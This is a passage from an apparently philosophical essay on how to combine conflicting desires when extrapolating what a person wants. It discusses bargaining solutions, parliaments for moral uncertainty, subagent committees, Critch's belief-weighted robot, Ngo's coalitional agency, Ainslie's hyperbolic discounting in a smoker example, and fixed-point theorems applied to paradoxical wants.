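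The last of the four conditions is the most disputed. If the man's employer allows him at most 6 extra hours of work, an even split is still available, so Nash's answer is still 5 hours each. But the work part could now get at most 6 hours, while the rest part could still get 10. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. Their rule gives the work part 3.75 hours and the rest part 6.25, which is 62.5% of each part's maximum. A unique answer therefore depends on the choice of conditions as well as on the disagreement point.

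### What a part gets without a deal

When two people bargain, the disagreement point is often a fact about the world. If a buyer and a seller can't agree on a price for a house, the seller keeps it. The parts of one mind can't walk away from each other, so it is less clear what they would have without an agreement.

Requiring efficiency doesn't fix this, because a policy that serves one party and ignores the other is still efficient. Critch (2017) makes this point in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which is about people or nations sharing one machine. He lists the parties' alternatives to a deal among the problems his theory leaves open.

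One candidate is what happens now when the man doesn't make up his mind. We could observe this, but using it would reward whichever part is best at disrupting his life. The part that exhausts Eric, the man in Sotala's example who can't refuse requests, would have a great deal of bargaining power.

More knowledge could remove some of this power. Suppose the work part can keep the man at his desk only because it falsely believes he will otherwise lose his job. Once it learns the truth, the disagreement point moves from (4, 0) to (0, 0), and the work part's share falls from 7 hours to 5, even though neither part has changed what it wants. This is another reason to correct the parts' beliefs before combining what they want. But some people are anxious by temperament, and in them the work part would keep its 4 hours whatever it learned.

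Another candidate is a fair starting point, such as (0, 0), regardless of what the parts could secure. Somebody then has to decide what is fair. If the theorist decides, the result partly reflects the theorist's views. If the man decides, he needs a meta-preference about how to treat his parts, and the parts may disagree about that too. For example, the work part could argue that it has earned its 4 hours by keeping him employed.

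### A parliament with imaginary lotteries

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a kind of bargaining with a built-in disagreement point for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works it out in more detail.

Each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks the theory is. The delegates make deals and then vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. This false belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small minorities, without any risk that an option with almost no support wins.

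In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and favor the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about vertebrates but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty think eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win. Few delegates like it best, but none strongly objects to it, and most strongly object to at least one of the other dishes.

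The same incentive could work for the man with ten free hours. Suppose each part has half the delegates, and values 5 hours at 20 and all 10 hours at 30, because the first few hours matter most. A lottery for all 10 hours is then worth 15 to each part and an even split is worth 20, so both prefer to split the time.

The number of delegates is harder to justify for parts than for theories. Kira's degrees of belief determine how many delegates each theory gets, so dividing a theory into ten versions doesn't give it more. But people don't have degrees of belief in a desire for rest, so its delegates can't be assigned this way. If every part gets the same number and rest is one of two parts, a theorist who divides it into sleep and play increases its share of the delegates from half to two thirds.

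Newberry and Ord concede that their parliament can produce circular preferences if it decides one question at a time, as the diner's voting parts did. It could avoid this by settling every choice in a life at once, but nobody could do that. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the parliament too loosely specified for its behavior to be predicted, and use the Nash bargaining solution to make it precise.

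### A member who wants to harm the rest

Arbital proposes something like Bostrom's parliament for settling disagreements in CEV, so that a few people who care a lot about animals could protect them from a majority that cares a little about something else. Thomas Cederborg describes a serious problem with this in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023).

Because the delegates expect a lottery, they bargain as if a random member might become dictator. Imagine that one member in a hundred sincerely wants to make everyone else suffer. Suppose that suffering is 100 times as bad for the others as the best outcome is good for them. If there is no deal, each of the others expects

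0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They should therefore accept a deal that is worth exactly nothing to them, in which the hostile member controls all the resources and merely leaves them alone.

Cederborg gives a worse example, in which a few fanatics want to punish all heretics as severely as possible. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a near certainty of a lesser one, and the heretics would agree because they fear the maximum punishment so much. The lesser punishment can still be extremely bad if a clever AI could think of something far worse.

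In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection as more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

Removing the imaginary lottery would remove the threat, but then any majority, however narrow, could do what it liked to everyone else. Cederborg instead suggests that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless the preference reflects concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it.

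The objection requires a part that wants the harm for its own sake, as the fanatics do, and few parts of a mind seem to be like that. The work part wants hours for work, and the rest part's frustration is only a side effect. Eric's protector makes him depressed only to give him an excuse, and it would presumably stop if he could say no. The closest real case may be a part that thinks the person deserves to suffer and resents anything he enjoys.

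If a man has such a part, the rest of the objection applies to him quite well. One terrible decision can destroy what took him years to build, which is more than one good decision usually gains him. Parts also often take turns in control, so a lottery is a fairly realistic picture of what happens without a deal. If the punishing part were in charge 1% of the time, or about four days a year, the other parts might do best to give up every pleasure to keep it quiet, a stable bargain that would badly misrepresent what he wants.

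Extrapolation might prevent this. If he blames himself for an accident he didn't cause, learning the truth could remove the wish to punish him before any bargaining began. Learning the truth might not remove that wish if he really did something unforgivable.

Cederborg's rule would exclude the punishing part's wish, because it is about the other parts and they would not approve of it. But within one mind, the rule excludes too much. Fred wants to be rid of his hatred of Steve. If his hatred counts as a part, this wish is also about another part and expresses no concern for its well-being, and that part would hardly approve. The rule would therefore discard the wish that made Yudkowsky leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

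### Parts that can each say no

Parts might also reach a settlement without any lottery, because each can block changes it dislikes. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that prefers any pizza topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

This agent's preferences are incomplete, so for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as it cost nothing, but this one would not. And unlike the diner with circular preferences, it can't be exploited through a series of trades.

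Wentworth explains such an agent as a committee. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and each can veto any change. Both agree to replace plain cheese with pepperoni, since the mushroom member loses nothing. The pepperoni member then vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom.

He argues that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over finitely many options. Each member scores every option, and the committee accepts a change only if no member's score falls. The smallest number of members that can reproduce the preferences is known in mathematics as the order dimension, and in the pizza example it is two.

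Such a committee's choices can depend on its history. If the man's two parts both have vetoes, any division of his ten hours is an equilibrium, because every change takes time from one of them. Whether he starts with 8 hours of work or 2, he stays there. His desires are settled in both cases, but his starting point alone determines what they are.

Wentworth suspects that an AI with a complete scan of a human brain would find several optimisers negotiating with one another rather than a single one. A commenter objected that people who often act against their own judgment look more like rival groups fighting for control than like a committee that needs unanimity. Another replied that only parts strong enough to block a particular decision need to count. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. The mathematics also shows only that a committee could produce the choices, not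 that one exists in the brain.

### Why the committee might merge

Four years later, Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) credit the new argument to a colleague, Nate, and illustrate it with a pizza they have to share.

| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
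| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to exchange their current pizza for another, and either can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. If they move from mushroom to anchovy, John loses 1 and David gains 2. If they then move from anchovy to pepperoni, David loses 1 and John gains 2, so each ends up 1 better off.

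The contract could still be bad for one of them. If pepperoni is offered much more often than anchovy, David will often lose his anchovy and rarely gain any. They can correct this by randomly deciding whether each veto disappears, with probabilities that leave the overall chance of ending up with anchovy unchanged. The only effect is then to turn some of their chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni, which both prefer.

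Wentworth and Lorell argue that members have a reason to keep signing such contracts until no remaining contract would help them, at which point the committee acts like a single agent with a utility function. They describe their argument as a sketch and point out some gaps. For example, the members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they accept or refuse a pizza, and two members with different beliefs might not find probabilities that suit both.

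The merger has more than one possible result, which makes it less encouraging for extrapolation. Wentworth and Lorell say choosing between the possible contracts is a bargaining problem, so the disagreement point matters again. Merging also doesn't help the man with ten hours if he wastes none of them. No other division of the hours would be better for both his parts, so they have nothing to gain from a contract, and he can keep whichever division he started with.

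The parts of a mind also need some way to enforce their agreements. John and David could ask a court to enforce a contract, but if the work part gives up Sunday in exchange for working undisturbed on Monday morning, nothing obviously stops the rest part from spending Monday in bed as well.

### Parts that predict different things

If the parts do merge, Harsanyi's weighted sum would describe the result when they have the same beliefs, but Critch showed that no fixed weights can describe it when their beliefs differ.

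In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. So both prefer the second policy before they see the cake.

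A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. Whatever the color, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, cuts the cake in half if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3. If her weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot can break ties by color, but one of them still expects at most 20.

To get 27 for both, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observed. If the weights start at 1/2 each and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, so she gets the cake. Critch proved that every efficient policy must follow this pattern at each step, from some pair of starting weights. If Alice and Bob had agreed on the probabilities, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor,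 and their relative weights would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) compare this to settling a bet. Two people who disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959 might bet $100 on it, even if neither has any other use for the answer.

The bet seems fair for Alice and Bob, who chose it knowing what the other believed, but less fair within one mind. Suppose the man's work part is 80% sure that a project will succeed, and his rest part is 80% sure that it will fail. If they start with equal weights and the project succeeds, the work part ends up with four times the rest part's weight, possibly for life. He would then rest less because his rest part had misjudged a project, even though that mistake is an odd reason to want less rest.

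Critch suggests that people who work roughly this way might experience the change as discovering the answer to a moral question. The man might sincerely report that he had learned the value of hard work from experience, when he had learned only which part of him predicts better.

The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Parts that learned everything relevant before bargaining would have much less to bet on, so their weights would change little. If they bargained first, the bets would already be in force when they learned the truth.

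### Coalitions that keep old goals

Parts that merge lose their separate claims once they agree. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that an agent could instead remain a coalition. He offers this as an alternative to the view that increasingly intelligent AIs will simplify their goals until they maximise one thing that humans would find worthless.

Ngo treats an agent's goals as parts that understand their situation and try to protect themselves. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal has to bargain with the others. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position, but they don't dominate.

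Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to reach heaven. If the believer learns that there is no heaven or hell, he could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. In Ngo's model, the outcome depends on bargaining. A simple goal can keep a lot of influence among much more sophisticated ones if it secured that influence early, as Ngo says his own childhood goals have done.

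He thinks such loyalty often requires little sacrifice, since an agent that becomes smarter and richer can usually satisfy its past selves easily. But he says a coalition's goals depend heavily on where it starts. So two extrapolations of the same person that began a few years apart could end with different coalitions, each with settled desires.

Ngo himself admits that it is speculative to suppose that parts, especially simple ones, understand their situation. He also asks what would make their agreements binding. A later self will be under great pressure to break a promise that an ignorant earlier self made, and the earlier self can't predict whether the later one will keep it. He tentatively answers that a self that breaks its predecessors' promises can't expect its successors to keep its own. He also worries that if every part has a say in every decision, the agent might become as dysfunctional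 as an old bureaucracy.

One commenter complained that the proposal doesn't define a goal or give any reason why an agent should consist of coalitions, except that coalitions avoid some problems with other models. Ngo later said that another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had convinced him that he had conflated the idea that an agent owes something to the parts it already has with the idea that large agents grow by merging smaller ones. A person could accept the first idea and reject the second. He might think, for example, that his wish to rest deserves some of his week even though it was never a separate agent.

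A more sympathetic commenter compared coalitional agents to the Persian and Roman empires, which let the communities they absorbed keep their religions and customs, and added in a footnote, "if you surrendered!" Those communities had joined on terms set by what the empire would have done to them if they had refused.

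## A smoker whose choice depends on predicting himself

Bargains between the parts of one mind are hard to enforce, even when the parts are the same man on different days. A smoker who resolves tonight not to smoke tomorrow can't punish tomorrow's self for breaking the resolution. Even if he knows all the facts about tobacco, he may want at night to refuse the next morning's cigarette and still want it when he wakes up.

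### How delay reverses a preference

People usually value a reward less if they have to wait for it. In the standard economic model, called exponential discounting, the value falls by the same percentage for each day of delay. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in the 1970s that people and animals discount hyperbolically instead, so that value falls steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the usual formula:

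value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and the smoker counts delay in days. A cigarette now is worth 60 to him, and abstaining brings better health worth 100 a day later. Today the health is worth 100/2 = 50, so he smokes. A day earlier, the cigarette was worth 60/2 = 30 and the health 100/3 = 33.3, so he wanted to abstain. His preference switches half a day before the cigarette, when both are worth 40.

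Exponential discounting can't produce this switch. If each day of delay halved the value of everything, the smoker would prefer the cigarette by 60 to 50 today and by 30 to 25 a day in advance.

Experimenters have found such reversals in both people and pigeons. According to Ainslie, people who prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three years often don't prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. All of these rewards are at least a year away, so excitement about an immediate reward can't be the whole explanation. In one of his early experiments, pigeons pecked a key whose only effect was to prevent a later choice between a small immediate meal and a larger delayed one.

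### Today's cigarette as a test case

The smoker faces the same choice every day. The table shows the total value he now places on today and the next three days, depending on what he does.

| Today | Next three days | Value to him now |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Smoke | 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 |
| Smoke | Abstain | 60 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 138.3 |
| Abstain | Smoke | 50 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 115 |
| Abstain | Abstain | 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3 |

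If he thinks today's choice has no bearing on the later ones, he smokes, because that gains him 10 whatever happens afterwards. But if he takes today's choice as evidence of what he will do on the next three days, he abstains, because abstaining throughout is worth 128.3 to him and smoking throughout is worth 125. He has to look at least three days ahead to choose this way. With only two later days, smoking throughout is worth 110 and abstaining 108.3, so he still smokes.

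Ainslie thinks willpower consists of this kind of reasoning. He describes it as bargaining between a person's successive selves, who share some goals, such as staying healthy, but disagree about whether to smoke tonight. Their situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Two nations in this position can deter each other by threatening to retaliate. If today's smoker gives in, tomorrow's may lose confidence that abstaining is worth the effort, and that threat is enough to deter today's smoker even though tomorrow's has no wish to retaliate.

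The most attractive row in the table is smoking today and abstaining afterwards. The smoker can have it only if he can explain why today doesn't count, for example because it is New Year's Eve. Ainslie points out that birthdays or Saturdays might then not count either. He thinks a resolution is easier to keep if there is a clear line between keeping and breaking it, as there is between some smoking and none. Dieters have no such line because they have to eat something. He reports that most smokers and about half of alcoholics quit for good, but only 5% of overweight dieters achieve long-term weight loss. Hunger probably also explains some of that difference.

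If the smoker believes that he will keep doing what he does today, he abstains. If he believes the same thing tomorrow, he abstains again, so his expectation comes true. If he instead believes that he will smoke on later days whatever he does today, he smokes today and, for the same reason, tomorrow, so this expectation also comes true. The cigarette is worth 60, the health is worth 100 and k is 1 in both equilibria, so his tastes don't determine which one occurs.

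Experience may not correct either belief, because the abstainer doesn't find out whether one cigarette would have led to more, and the smoker doesn't find out whether one day of abstinence would have lasted.

### Choosing a series of rewards at once

Ainslie's theory predicts that people will be more patient if one decision settles a whole series of rewards, because the values of the later rewards add up. It also predicts that they will be more patient if they remain free to choose each time but treat the first choice as a sign of how they will choose later. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the first prediction.

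In an experiment that Ainslie describes, the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student preferred to a larger, later one. Some students then made this choice five times, several days apart. Others chose once for all five occasions, and a much larger proportion of them took the later payments. The result was the same when the rewards were slices of pizza instead of money.

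In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found a similar effect in eight rats. One lever gave 25 to 150 microlitres of sugar water at once, and the other always gave 150 microlitres after three seconds. Each press delivered the chosen reward once in half of the 72 sessions, and three times in a row, with the same delay each time, in the other half. The rats chose the delayed reward more often when it came in threes, a statistically significant difference in both halves of the experiment (p < 0.001 and p = 0.03). The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, since the other amounts made the choice easy.

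The result suggests that the effect doesn't depend on culture or on following instructions. But rats presumably don't see a lever press as a precedent, so the result supports the claim that delayed values add up but not the claim about bargaining.

In the earlier human experiments, choosing for a series also meant choosing between larger totals, and people tend to be more patient about larger sums. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, avoided this problem by keeping the totals fixed. They asked 252 people online to choose between a hypothetical $500 starting now and $1,000 starting later, with each total split into one, three or nine instalments. Participants would typically accept a delay of about 266 days for the larger sum with a single payment, 443 days with three instalments and 715 days with nine. These averages were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts,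 but individuals varied too much to show that the formula was accurate.

*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022) found this effect in cigarette smokers. This is relevant because smokers may think of ill health as a loss rather than good health as a reward.

The man in the table is tempted by the chance to make an exception tomorrow, and choosing once for a whole series removes that chance. A better test of self-prediction lets people choose separately each time. Kirby and Guastello did this with a third group of students, whom they told that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones. These students were more patient than those who were told nothing and less patient than those who chose once for the whole series. But Stein and Madden note that for money, the effect of this suggestion was not statistically significant.

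Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and two colleagues (2010) offered smokers and non-smokers four paid choices, two weeks apart, between a smaller sum after one day and a larger sum after ten. The smokers became more patient when they heard the same suggestion, while the non-smokers did not. The systematic review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) found only four experiments on choosing in series, three of which had positive results. There is therefore still little evidence that people become more patient just by treating a choice as a precedent. Ainslie thinks the best argument for his theory may be that it is simpler than its rivals.

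### Binding oneself and paying for willpower

The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1956 that people who don't discount exponentially should expect their preferences to change and plan accordingly. One strategy is to bind oneself, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Tonight the smoker values tomorrow's health at 33.3 and tomorrow's cigarette at 30, so he would give up to 3.3 to have a friend lock the cigarettes away.

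If he can't bind himself, he can still choose the best plan that his later selves will carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. For example, if he knows that he will smoke and that smoking will ruin his morning run, he shouldn't pay for a running club. This is sensible, but it treats his smoking tomorrow as fixed. Ainslie objects that people sometimes pay full attention to a temptation, reconsider their plans and still refuse, and that a theory of self-control should explain how.

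The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (2006) tried to explain it with a far-sighted self that must exert effort to restrain a short-sighted one. If the far-sighted self doesn't discount over a single day, it will make the smoker abstain when the effort required is less than 100 − 60 = 40, and let him smoke when it is more. Fudenberg and Levine consider the model's unique equilibrium an advantage. If they are right, enough facts about a person's tastes and how much effort restraint takes would determine what he does.

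Ainslie replies that resisting is often easiest for people who are sure they will resist. He cites a 2005 study of Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath and report that abstaining takes little effort. Their taste for tobacco presumably doesn't change when the Sabbath begins. They may differ from the smoker in the table mainly in what they expect of themselves, though it must also help that nobody around them is smoking.

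### Evidence and cause

The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a different problem in "Planning and Temptation", reprinted in his *Faces of Intention* (1999). Today's choice may be evidence of later choices without causing them. Suppose a gene caused both the desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself was harmless. Refusing a cigarette would then be evidence of a lower risk of cancer, but it wouldn't reduce that risk. In the same way, the smoker's abstinence today might show that he is likely to abstain later without making him more likely to do so. He would then be wrong to give up 10 today for the sake of the next three days.

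Ainslie answers that a choice does affect later ones, by changing what the person expects to do. The smoker will remember tomorrow what he did today, and his expectations will reflect it. Similarly, a recovering alcoholic who takes one drink becomes less confident that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason to refuse the next.

Ainslie supports this with a thought experiment that he and John Monterosso published in 1999. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either, because it will do no further harm. In the table, smoking today scores higher in both cases, by 125 to 115 and by 138.3 to 128.3. Ainslie concludes that today's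 choice matters to her as a precedent.

But the angel's announcement makes today's choice neither a cause of the later ones nor evidence about them, so the example doesn't answer Bratman. A better test would be a smoker who forgets every night whether he smoked that day. Today's choice would still be evidence about tomorrow's, because the same man with the same habits makes both, but it could no longer influence tomorrow's through his memory. Ainslie's answer gives this man no reason to abstain, and Bratman would presumably agree that he has none.

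For people with ordinary memories, Ainslie's answer to Bratman seems good enough. A man can follow the rule of abstaining as long as his record is clean and giving up once he has broken it. While his record is clean, he expects to keep abstaining if he abstains today, which gives him a reason to do so. If he breaks it, he expects to go on smoking and has no reason to stop. Both expectations are correct, and today's choice makes a real difference. But he could also smoke every day whatever his record, and expect to do so, so Ainslie's answer doesn't rule out this second equilibrium.

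### Which smoker to consult

An extrapolation procedure applied at the moment of temptation will show that the smoker wants the cigarette, while the same procedure applied the evening before will show that he doesn't. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* (2001) describes the same pattern in someone like Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them by drinking in the afternoon.

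Counting the selves favors abstinence, because every self more than half a day before the cigarette prefers to abstain. But the size of this majority depends on how far back the count begins, much as the rest part's share of delegates depended on how finely a theorist divided that part.

Yudkowsky's clause "were more the people we wished we were" also seems to favor abstinence, since the smoker wishes he would want to abstain tomorrow. But in this simple model he has no such wish about today, and tomorrow he will again want to become patient from the following day.

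Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Bratman's principle that people shouldn't form an intention if they believe they should rationally abandon it when the time comes. If what the smoker wants tomorrow morning settles what is rational for him then, he can't rationally resolve tonight to abstain. In a 1998 essay, "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", Bratman proposed that it can be rational to keep a resolution if the person would later be glad to have kept it and would regret having given in. The smoker probably meets this condition, since by the next day the pleasure would be over and his health would be better.

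Hindsight is also biased, though, because someone looking back on a pleasure no longer stands to gain it. Ainslie warns that people who are especially afraid of their impulses may come to treat even getting close to a temptation as a lapse. A man who never took a day off might be glad every evening that he had kept working and still not have the life he wanted.

The procedure could compare the two equilibria instead of choosing one smoker. Even today's smoker, with the cigarette in front of him, prefers four days of abstaining to four days of smoking, by 128.3 to 125. His earlier selves also prefer abstaining, so the procedure can choose between those two patterns without weights or a disagreement point.

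Over short periods, a small change in the values can undo the agreement. If the cigarette were worth 62 instead of 60, he would prefer to smoke on all four days, by 129.2 to 128.3. Over five days he would prefer to abstain again, by 145 to 141.6. Whoever designs the procedure therefore has to decide how many days to include, although longer periods consistently favor abstinence in this example.

### What full self-knowledge would change

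"Knew more" presumably includes knowing how one will behave. Suppose an AI that predicts the smoker perfectly tells him each morning what he will do from the next day on.

If the AI tells him that he will smoke whatever he does today, he smokes, and the forecast comes true. If it tells him that he will abstain whatever he does today, he has one last cigarette. The same forecast would have the same effect tomorrow, so it would turn out false. If it tells him that he will go on as he does today, he abstains, and this forecast can also remain true. The AI could therefore truthfully make either the first or the third forecast. It can't choose between them by checking which is accurate, because that depends on which one he hears.

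Some kinds of knowledge would remove an equilibrium, but it might be the better one, in which the smoker abstains. Suppose he knew which day would bring his last chance to smoke. He would smoke that day, because he would have no later choices to protect. The day before, knowing he would smoke on the last day anyway, he would again have nothing to protect, so he would smoke then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to today. He would smoke every day, even though today he would rather abstain every day. In practice, uncertainty about the last day helps him abstain, so a procedure that gave him every fact could make him worse off by his own standards.

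A man who has tried to quit many times may also be unable to reach the abstaining equilibrium by thinking. Ainslie suggests that people who keep failing in one kind of situation stop trying to use willpower there, to protect their confidence elsewhere. They tell themselves, for example, that they just have to smoke after a meal. He could understand the whole table and still reasonably expect to smoke tomorrow, because he always has. A friend who locked his cigarettes away for a month might help him more than any argument, if he came to see the month as evidence that he could manage without them.

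## A banana wanted only when it is withheld

The smoker could settle into either of two patterns, depending on what he expected of himself, but with some desires a person has no pattern to settle into. In Yudkowsky's example of muddle, a man who got a banana tomorrow would not want one, but if he didn't get one, he would complain indignantly that he wanted one.

This man wants the banana only when he doesn't have it, and once he has it, he would rather not. This is stranger than ordinary appetite, since most people stop wanting a banana after eating one but don't regret eating it. A more familiar and more serious case is a woman who wants a partner only while he keeps his distance.

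Let g be 1 if an AI gives the man the banana and 0 if it doesn't. He wants the banana when g is 0 and not when g is 1, so his desire is 1 − g. For the AI to do what he will want, its action has to match his desire:

g = 1 − g

A yes-or-no answer sets g to either 0 or 1. If g is 0, the right-hand side is 1, so he lacks a banana that he wants. If g is 1, the right-hand side is 0, so he has a banana that he doesn't want.

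Yudkowsky's precaution against too much muddle is to leave the problem pending, but the man has no banana in the meantime, so g is 0 and he complains. Doing nothing is therefore still one of the two wrong answers, though it is harmless enough here because so little is at stake.

More knowledge might help. If the man learned that he would be dissatisfied either way, he might laugh at himself and stop caring about bananas. But the woman who wants only distant partners may already know this about herself. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty.

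For a man who wants whatever he gets, the equation is g = g, and both answers satisfy it. The AI can't disappoint him, but his desires also give it no reason to choose one answer over the other. That hardly matters for bananas, but it would if the AI were choosing his religion and he would sincerely embrace any that it chose.

### Imitators and rebels

The same two patterns appear when the parts of a mind react to each other. Suppose one part of a woman wants to go to a party exactly when a second part does, while the second part always wants the opposite of the first. If x and y stand for what the first and second parts want, with 1 for going and 0 for staying in, then x = y and y = 1 − x.

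Suppose both parts start out wanting to go. The rebel switches to staying in, and the imitator follows. The rebel then switches back to going, the imitator follows again, and they are back where they started. Every combination leaves one part wanting to change, so there is no settled pair of definite desires.

Two imitators have two settled pairs of desires, one in which both want to go and one in which both want to stay in. If they start out disagreeing and always reconsider at the same moment, they swap desires forever. If they take turns, the first to reconsider joins the other, so the part that reconsiders second gets its way. Two rebels also have two settled pairs, and in each, one part wants to go and the other wants to stay in.

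*Paradoxical Desires* (Jerzak 2018) describes both patterns in groups of people. In one case, a man and his dining companions each want most of all to eat wherever the others most want to eat. They have no other desires to guide them, so they stay where they are. In the other case, Mal's strongest desire is that her acquaintance Ben not get what he most desires, and Ben's strongest desire is that Mal get what she most desires.

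Ben, the imitator, wants only for Mal to get what she wants, while Mal, the rebel, wants Ben not to get what he wants. If Mal gets what she wants, then Ben doesn't get what he wants, which means that Mal doesn't get what she wants. If Mal doesn't get what she wants, then Ben gets what he wants, which means that Mal does get what she wants.

Jerzak points out that each desire is coherent by itself. If Ben had wanted a beer, Mal's wish to see him frustrated would have caused no logical problem. So a procedure that checked each part of a mind separately for incoherence could pass both parts and still reach no settled answer when it combined them. Baumann (2017) argues in *Necessarily Incompatible Consistent Wants* that one person's wants can be consistent with each other and still necessarily incompatible, and that this is not rare.

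### Giving the banana with some probability

An AI has more choices if it can use a lottery. Let g now be the probability that the man gets the banana, and suppose that the higher g is, the lower he would want it to be. If he would want the probability to be 1 − g, it matches what he wants when g = 1 − g, which gives g = 1/2.

A solution exists whenever his desire changes without jumps. Let f(g) be the probability he would want if the actual probability were g. At g = 0, f(g) can't be lower than g, and at g = 1 it can't be higher. So f(g) must equal g for some g from 0 to 1, and that g is a fixed point.

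Around 1910, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved more generally that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a fixed point, whatever the number of dimensions. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) The theorem covers a mind with hundreds of parts, each of which wants something to a degree between 0 and 1 that varies continuously with the others' desires. For the imitator and the rebel, the fixed point is x = y = 1/2.

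But the AI's coin toss leaves the man as certain to be dissatisfied as he was before, because he wants a banana only when he doesn't have one. A coin toss helps only someone who cares about the chance itself. Two parts of a mind with equal claims to an evening might both agree to a fair toss and accept the result, but this man won't accept either result.

Brouwer's theorem also guarantees only that a fixed point exists. The man who wants whatever he is getting has infinitely many fixed points, because every probability satisfies g = g. The man who wants 1 − g may never reach his fixed point of 1/2 by reflecting, just as the woman who alternated between 2 and 10 hours alone never settled on 6.

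Some desires switch abruptly. Suppose the man wants to be certain of getting the banana whenever its probability is below 1/2, and doesn't want it at all when the probability is 1/2 or more. No probability matches the one he wants, because the one he wants jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and is never anything in between.

In 1941, the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to cases in which a person would accept several answers. If the man is indifferent at exactly 1/2 and would accept any probability from 0 to 1, then he would accept 1/2, so the probability can stay there. The theorem requires that he always accept at least one answer, and that if he accepts two, he also accept every answer between them. It also requires that if a series of probabilities approaches some value, and the answers he accepts at those probabilities approach some answer, he accept that answer at that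 value. Nash used this theorem in 1950 to show that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players can randomise.

The man's indifference has to be real. If he hates gambling, then when the probability of a banana is 1/2 he might accept getting one for certain or going without for certain, but reject any gamble between the two. He would then have no equilibrium, and a theorist who made him indifferent so that the theorem applied would be changing his desires rather than extrapolating them. Even if he really is indifferent, he will be dissatisfied again once the coin lands.

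### Leaving some desires undetermined

The philosopher Saul Kripke found a different kind of fixed point in "Outline of a Theory of Truth" (1975), which deals with the liar paradox. The paradox arises from sentences such as "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false gives the same equation as the banana example.

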